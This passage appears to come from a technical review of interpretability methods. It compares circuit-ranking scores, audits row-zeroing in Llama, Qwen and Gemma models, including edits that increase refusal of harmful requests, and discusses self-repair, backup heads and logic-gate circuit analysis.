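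They therefore introduced compactness. At each circuit size, they measure the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the original answer to the counterfactual one, then average these shares over size on a logarithmic scale. On the benchmark's ten sizes, circuits with up to 1% of the components now determine a third of the score. Overshoot does not raise the score, because each prompt counts only as right or wrong. But a circuit that barely prefers the original answer gets full credit, so compactness does not measure how closely a circuit matches the model either.

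Matryoshka attribution tops the leaderboard but does worse than IG-inputs on this measure, averaging 0.83 for edges on the validation data, compared with 0.93. Drawing the budget k evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that training includes more small circuits, raised its average to 0.92.

The benchmark does not include MLP neurons, meaning activations before the down-projection, so Arora and colleagues added tests for them. They scored each neuron at each token position in Llama 3.1 8B on the four subject–verb agreement templates from Marks and colleagues and on four arithmetic tasks (addition, months, weekdays and hours). They did the same for SAE features of the MLP outputs, with a separate score for each SAE's error term. The table shows averages over the eight tasks. DBM is an older method that learns a mask with a penalty on the mask's size.

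| Ranking | Neurons, CPR | Neurons, compactness | SAE features, CPR | SAE features, compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, even budget | 6.22 | 0.56 | 5.83 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka, logarithmic budget | 3.90 | 0.62 | 3.73 | 0.58 |
| IG, ten steps | 1.47 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| DBM | 4.76 | 0.25 | 2.12 | 0.31 |

The standard version, with an even budget, has over four times the CPR of IG but lower compactness. The logarithmic version is slightly ahead of IG on compactness and has less overshoot. CPR can be misleading for neurons, since DBM has more than three times the CPR of IG but is far worse at finding small circuits.

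A control without learning shows what training adds. For neurons, the control had a CPR of 1.51 and a compactness of 0.60, almost the same as IG. Standard training quadrupled CPR and lowered compactness to 0.56. Ten-step IG is therefore still a strong choice for finding a short list of neurons that preserves the model's answer, and learning the ranking improves on it only slightly, if at all.

SAE features did not overtake neurons in these results, even with a better method for selecting both. Neurons scored at least as well as features on both measures in three of the four rows, and lost only on compactness with DBM. The comparison is not exact, because an SAE has more features than its layer has neurons, which stretches the logarithmic scale.

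### Removing the circuit

Matryoshka attribution trains for faithfulness, because it patches the components outside the circuit and optimises for preserving the behaviour. This objective does not favour completeness. If the output is max(a, b) with a = 1 and b = 0.9, and both are 0 on the counterfactual prompt, a alone determines the output from the first step. The redundant neuron b then gets the same score as a neuron with no effect.

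Similarly, Arora and colleagues report that in GPT-2 small the ranking methods consistently place one of the known backup heads for indirect object identification very low. This is correct if the goal is a faithful circuit, but a complete circuit would need to include that head.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested removal directly by patching the top-ranked attention heads and measuring how much of the behaviour disappears. They used five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The share that disappears equals 1 minus the completeness ratio, so higher is better. They also subtracted the average damage to the other tasks, which shows whether the heads are specific to the task or important in general. The table averages over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale and gives no credit for values above 1.

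| Ranking of heads | Behaviour kept by the circuit | Behaviour lost on removal | Loss minus damage to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

When scoring gives no credit for overshoot, Matryoshka attribution is about as faithful as the best methods here, but it is no better than a single gradient at finding heads whose removal destroys the behaviour. The heads it finds are also the least specific to their task.

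JuntaLearner also learns a ranking, but it patches the selected heads instead of the unselected ones and looks for the largest drop in the metric. It starts with large groups of heads, which can include a head together with its backup, and moves on to smaller ones. Training on groups gave better results than training on single heads in all three models. The average improvement over exact patching is tiny, and the main advantage is speed on large models. On Llama, training took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching.

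The objective can also be reversed in Matryoshka attribution. When Arora and colleagues patched the top k components during training and aimed for the counterfactual answer, the rankings did better on removal tests but worse on CPR and compactness. A third version, which chose between the two objectives at random at each step, also lowered the two main scores. They ran this comparison on heads and whole MLPs, so the achievable completeness of a learned circuit of individual neurons remains unmeasured.

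## Zeroing neuron rows: an audit of seven scoring methods

Most circuit tests overwrite activations while the model runs. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, set rows of the weight matrices to zero instead, which leaves an ordinary but damaged model. They used this to compare seven methods of ranking rows, testing first how well the damaged model predicts text and then whether it refuses harmful requests. Scores based on gradients or relevance were far better than the others at finding rows the model can do without. The results are less informative about which rows the model needs.

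### Rows and neurons

A linear layer computes y = Wx, and each row of W produces one coordinate of y. Zeroing row i, along with its bias if it has one, fixes y_i at 0 for every input and token position. Eswar and colleagues call each row a neuron and rank the rows of all the attention and MLP matrices in a single list, which has 1,376,256 entries for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

Two-thirds of these rows belong to the gate and up-projections. An MLP neuron in the usual sense is the product of a gate value and an up-projection value, so zeroing either row switches it off. Zeroing a row of the down-projection instead removes one coordinate of the MLP output. Randomly zeroing 30% of the rows leaves both of a neuron's rows intact with probability 0.7² = 0.49, so about half of the neurons stop working. This helps explain why random removal does so much damage.

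### Removing the lowest-ranked rows

If a ranking is good, zeroing the rows at the bottom should do little harm. Eswar and colleagues zeroed between 5% and 90% of the rows in five models: Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. A model that guesses uniformly has a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3. The seven scores were:

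- random numbers
- magnitude, the average absolute weight in the row
- Wanda, a pruning score that multiplies each absolute weight by the typical size of its input and adds up the results
- mean activation, the average absolute output of the row
- relevance propagation, in the AttnLRP version
- integrated gradients (IG), with 16 steps from a zero baseline
- a combination that averages the ranks from IG and relevance propagation.

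The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with 30% of its rows zeroed. The last column is average accuracy on eight standard tasks after zeroing the lowest-ranked rows.

| Score | Perplexity, lowest-ranked rows zeroed | Perplexity, highest-ranked rows zeroed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 10.6 | 10.6 | 0.671 |
| Combination | 66.1 | 1.54 million | 0.392 |
| IG | 97.8 | 1.40 million | 0.383 |
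| Relevance propagation | 830 | 8.32 million | 0.292 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 0.93 million | 0.299 |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 0.98 million | 0.285 |
| Random | 762,286 | 0.65 million | 0.316 |
| Magnitude | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 0.308 |

With the last four scores, the model does worse than uniform guessing, so the differences between them mean little. Even the combination raises perplexity sixfold, so 30% is far more than can be removed without serious damage. Relevance propagation does well on perplexity, but it leaves the model slightly less accurate than random removal does.

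As a control, Eswar and colleagues zeroed random rows, taking the same number from each layer as relevance propagation did. Perplexity was 459, better than the 830 from the rows relevance propagation chose. Random rows also did better on Qwen3-8B, with a perplexity of 649 against 724. Relevance propagation's advantage over the simpler scores therefore comes from how many rows it removes in each layer, and its ranking within layers is no better than chance in this test. For IG, by contrast, the matched random rows gave a perplexity of 1,301 in Llama, compared with 97.8 for the rows IG chose.

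After the combination succeeded, Eswar and colleagues looked at where the two methods disagree. They zeroed only the rows that relevance propagation ranked in the bottom 30% but IG did not, which gave a perplexity of 28.0, and they suggest that disagreement is more informative than agreement. But the two bottom lists share about two-thirds of their rows, so if they added no other rows, this set was only about 10% of the model's rows. The combination did better at that size, with a perplexity of 16.2.

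Gemma was an exception at low removal rates. Zeroing the bottom 10% of rows by Wanda or mean activation left its perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while zeroing the bottom 10% by IG raised it to 57.1. The rows ranked lowest by Wanda and mean activation probably output almost nothing on text, so their low activation is a good reason to remove them. At 15%, perplexity rose to 680 with mean activation and about 15,000 with Wanda.

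### Repeatable rankings

An easy way to check a ranking is to recompute it on different data and see whether it changes. Eswar and colleagues compared scores computed from 8 passages with scores from 128. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rank correlation was 0.9998 for Wanda and 0.994 for mean activation, both of which failed the removal test. It was 0.965 for IG and 0.913 for relevance propagation.

They call the most stable method the least faithful, apparently referring to mean activation, but by their own numbers Wanda was more stable and magnitude did more damage. The broader point that a stable method can be unfaithful still holds. Magnitude illustrates it best, because it uses no data and so its ranking is perfectly repeatable, yet it had the worst result in the table.

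A ranking can also change because more data improves it. Using 128 passages instead of 8 lowered the perplexity after removal from 123 to 98 for IG and from 1,092 to 830 for relevance propagation.

### The validity gap

To summarise both removal tests in one number, Eswar and colleagues subtract one perplexity from the other:

validity gap = perplexity with the highest-ranked rows zeroed − perplexity with the lowest-ranked rows zeroed.

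For IG in Llama 3.1 8B, the perplexity gap is 1.40 million minus 98. The bottom rows contribute less than 0.01% of the gap, although their results separate the good methods from the bad ones. Mean activation fails the bottom test and still has a gap of 790,875. On Qwen3-8B, two weak methods have the largest gaps. The last column below instead subtracts average losses, which are the natural logarithms of the perplexities.

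| Score, Qwen3-8B, 30% zeroed | Lowest-ranked | Highest-ranked | Validity gap | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 7.38 million | 1.66 billion | 1.65 billion | 5.4 |
| Mean activation | 65,913 | 311 million | 311 million | 8.5 |
| Relevance propagation | 724 | 37.4 million | 37.4 million | 10.9 |
| Combination | 187 | 28.3 million | 28.3 million | 11.9 |
| IG | 229 | 26.8 million | 26.8 million | 11.7 |
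| Random | 7.19 million | 2.09 million | −5.10 million | −1.2 |
| Wanda | 19.5 million | 9.67 million | −9.78 million | −0.7 |

IG, relevance propagation and their combination rank ahead of the other four methods in all five models when compared by loss. The audit's main conclusion therefore holds, but the validity gap is a poor measure of it.

The gap is also very noisy. Eswar and colleagues say a random ranking should have a gap near zero, but theirs had gaps of −5.10 million on Qwen and about −3 billion on Gemma. Once a model is broken, its perplexity mostly reflects how confidently it makes mistakes. On Llama 3.1 8B, relevance propagation has by far the largest gap at 30% removal. But zeroing its top 35% instead of its top 30% lowers perplexity from 8.32 million to 1.40 million, which is less than IG's 1.82 million at 35%.

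### Is the damage just shock?

Removing part of a network can put it into states that never occurred in training, which is called distribution shift. Eswar and colleagues argue that distribution shift does not explain their results, because both halves of the validity gap involve zeroing the same number of rows, so any general effect cancels out. But it cancels only if it adds the same amount to both perplexities, which is unlikely when one is 98 and the other is over a million.

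They also point out that random removal does not produce a positive gap. But removing either of two random sets of rows should cause the same shock on average, so the expected gap between them is zero however large the shock is.

The bottom test is better evidence. Zeroing 30% of the rows gives a perplexity of 98 when they are the rows IG scores lowest and 762,286 when they are chosen at random, so the number of zeroed rows cannot explain the difference. The doubt remains for the top rows, because zeroing a row also removes any constant offset that later layers depend on.

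Their other two arguments are based on a second experiment, in which zeroing random rows from the same layers does not produce the desired effect and the edited model still answers harmless requests.

### Making a model refuse

This second experiment tests whether the scores can find rows that matter for one behaviour. Eswar and colleagues tried to make four instruction-tuned models refuse harmful requests by zeroing the rows that favour compliance:

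1. Define a metric as the average logit of tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average logit of tokens that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure".
2. Use IG or relevance propagation to score how strongly each row pushes this metric towards compliance, on 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.
3. Convert the scores to ranks and subtract the harmless ranks from the harmful ones, which cancels rows that favour compliance in general.
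4. Subtract a penalty for rows that matter for ordinary text.
5. Zero the top k% of rows.

A classifier then labelled the replies to 500 harmful and 500 matched harmless prompts. Eswar and colleagues tried about 36 combinations of k and the penalty. Among those where the model refused at most 10% of the harmless prompts and kept its perplexity below 100, they reported the one with the most refusals of harmful prompts. The reported rates are therefore somewhat optimistic, although neighbouring settings came within 0.1 to 0.2 of them.

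The table shows results for relevance propagation in Llama 3.1 8B. Before the edit, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests ranged from 2.4% (legal) to 48.8% (hate), and it solved 51% of a set of school maths problems. The control zeroed random rows, with the same number from each layer.

| Type of request | Rows zeroed | Refusal, selected rows | Refusal, random rows | Perplexity after edit | Maths accuracy after edit |
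|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% | 13 | 29% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% | 13 | 19% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% | 13 | 23% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% | 40 | 0% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% | 50 | 0% |

The control shows that the choice of rows within each layer matters here, unlike in the perplexity test. The evidence is strongest for the first three types of request. Zeroing a random 10% of rows raised the base model's perplexity to about 40,000, and a model that produces nonsense can't refuse requests, so the near-zero refusal rates for medical and legal requests may be weak evidence.

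The edit also affects more than the model's ability to recognise harm. The edited models rarely refused the matched harmless prompts about hate and crime, but on a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Maths accuracy fell sharply even where perplexity hardly changed. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge that the metric and the classifier both respond to the wording of refusals, so some of the effect could be a change in how answers begin. Refusal rates also rose on another benchmark, which covers 45 categories of harm, so a change in wording is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

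IG gave higher refusal rates than relevance propagation in 9 of 10 comparisons on the two smaller Llama models, but on the larger Llama and Qwen, each method gave higher rates in half of the comparisons. Selecting rows by mean activation backfired, lowering refusal of hateful requests in Llama 3.1 8B from 48.8% to 12.4%.

### Different rows, similar effects

Zeroing the rows chosen by IG or by relevance propagation produced refusal, but the two methods chose largely different rows. Rows in both methods' top 1% made up 3% to 6% of all distinct rows across the two lists, or roughly 6% to 11% of each list. For hate in Llama 3.1 8B, the lists shared about 1,500 of the 13,800 rows in each, while two random lists of that size would share about 140.

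Counting shared rows may understate the agreement between the two methods. If one selects a neuron's gate row and the other its up-projection row, the selections share no row, but zeroing either row switches off the same neuron. This could happen often, because 77.6% of relevance propagation's top rows in this model came from those two matrices. Counting shared neurons would measure how different the two selections are.

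Eswar and colleagues conclude that many sets of rows can produce refusal. They call a scoring method faithful if zeroing its top rows has the intended effect (sufficiency) and zeroing random rows from the same layers does not (specificity). They don't claim that the top rows are necessary or unique, and they say that presenting such rows as the model's mechanism requires stronger evidence.

This kind of sufficiency differs from faithfulness because the experimenters remove the selected rows. The experiment is closer to a completeness test for compliance.

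Eswar and colleagues describe the many workable sets as redundancy, but the term can mislead. Zeroing either of two such sets makes the model refuse, so compliance depends on both. If the sets were backups for each other, the model would still comply after either one was zeroed. A simple sum could produce this pattern. Suppose ten rows each add 1 to a compliance score and the model complies if the total is above 6.5. Zeroing any four rows lowers the total to 6 and causes a refusal, so two sets of four can both work without sharing a row, even though no row is a backup for another.

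### Compensation by later layers

Researchers have found stronger signs of backups among attention layers and heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model by its direct contribution to the top token's logit and by how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. The fall was usually smaller than the direct contribution, although they had expected it to be larger because ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Some late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and might have encouraged backups.

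Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of compensation for single attention heads in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

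Some of this repair, possibly 30%, comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the correct logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves 14.5, and if the remaining contributions grow by 2%, the logit becomes 14.79. It falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to a few MLP neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less once it is gone.

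Such compensation can hide a component from methods that score the intact model. For example, these methods can miss the heads in GPT-2 small that can take over from the three main name-copying heads. To find these backups, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of ablating each remaining head, both with the three main heads present and with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew.

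This method ranked a known backup above a random other head 94.1% of the time. The rate was 65.0% for attribution patching and 66.5% for its GradDrop version, which Kramár and colleagues had hoped would help with compensation. Adding the heads found this way to the circuit lowered an incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24. However, the experimenter must already know which heads to remove first. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method's rate fell to about 40%.

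The term "backup" suggests that a component switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two core neurons in each model that account for 53% to 57% of the effect. They then changed the core's signal gradually and measured the contribution E of later units, most of which fit a straight line:

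E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the core no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when its signal is reversed. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight. If own = 1 and γ = −1, the unit contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the core's signal is gone. It looks like a dormant backup, although its response to the core does not change.

Of 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to results at three values of λ predicted the results at values in between fairly well, but many smooth curves look nearly straight over a short range. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights directly promote or suppress words for true and false, so the share of counterweights may differ among other units.

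If a circuit omits a neuron that opposes its effect, its faithfulness can exceed 1. Its completeness score can still be perfect, because the omitted neuron may have nothing left to oppose once the circuit is removed.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues describe circuits as combinations of logic gates, and their method can find backups without first identifying the main components. They search for circuits both by noising, which replaces original activations with counterfactual ones, and by denoising, which does the reverse. They classify connections found only by noising as inputs to AND gates, those found only by denoising as inputs to OR gates, and those found by both as inputs to ADDER gates.

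To check the labels, they removed one or both of two connections to the same component in GPT-2 small and measured how much of the component's effect on the output remained.

| Connections kept | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.32 or 0.36 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Combining the two searches made the circuits more complete. On indirect object identification, the model's accuracy was 29% after removing a 5,000-connection circuit found by attribution patching, and 9% after removing one of the same size found by the combined search. With two other search methods, the combined circuits were about as faithful as those found by noising alone. They were more faithful with attribution patching, which misses both inputs to an OR gate when it only uses noising. The combined search takes at most twice as much computation as the original.

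The inputs to an OR gate nearly always had the same function, as expected of backups, while the inputs to an AND gate usually had different functions. For the labels to be right, the two searches must return about the same number of connections. If one returns many more, some ADDER inputs end up in the wrong group. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that other gates may exist, such as XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

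Even the combined search can miss a backup if the scores come from single interventions. Suppose the output is max(a, b) × c, with all three neurons at 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. Noising a has no effect because b is still on, and denoising a has no effect because c is still off. The same is true of b, so both score zero in both directions. Conditional co-ablation would find b only if the experimenter already knew to remove a.
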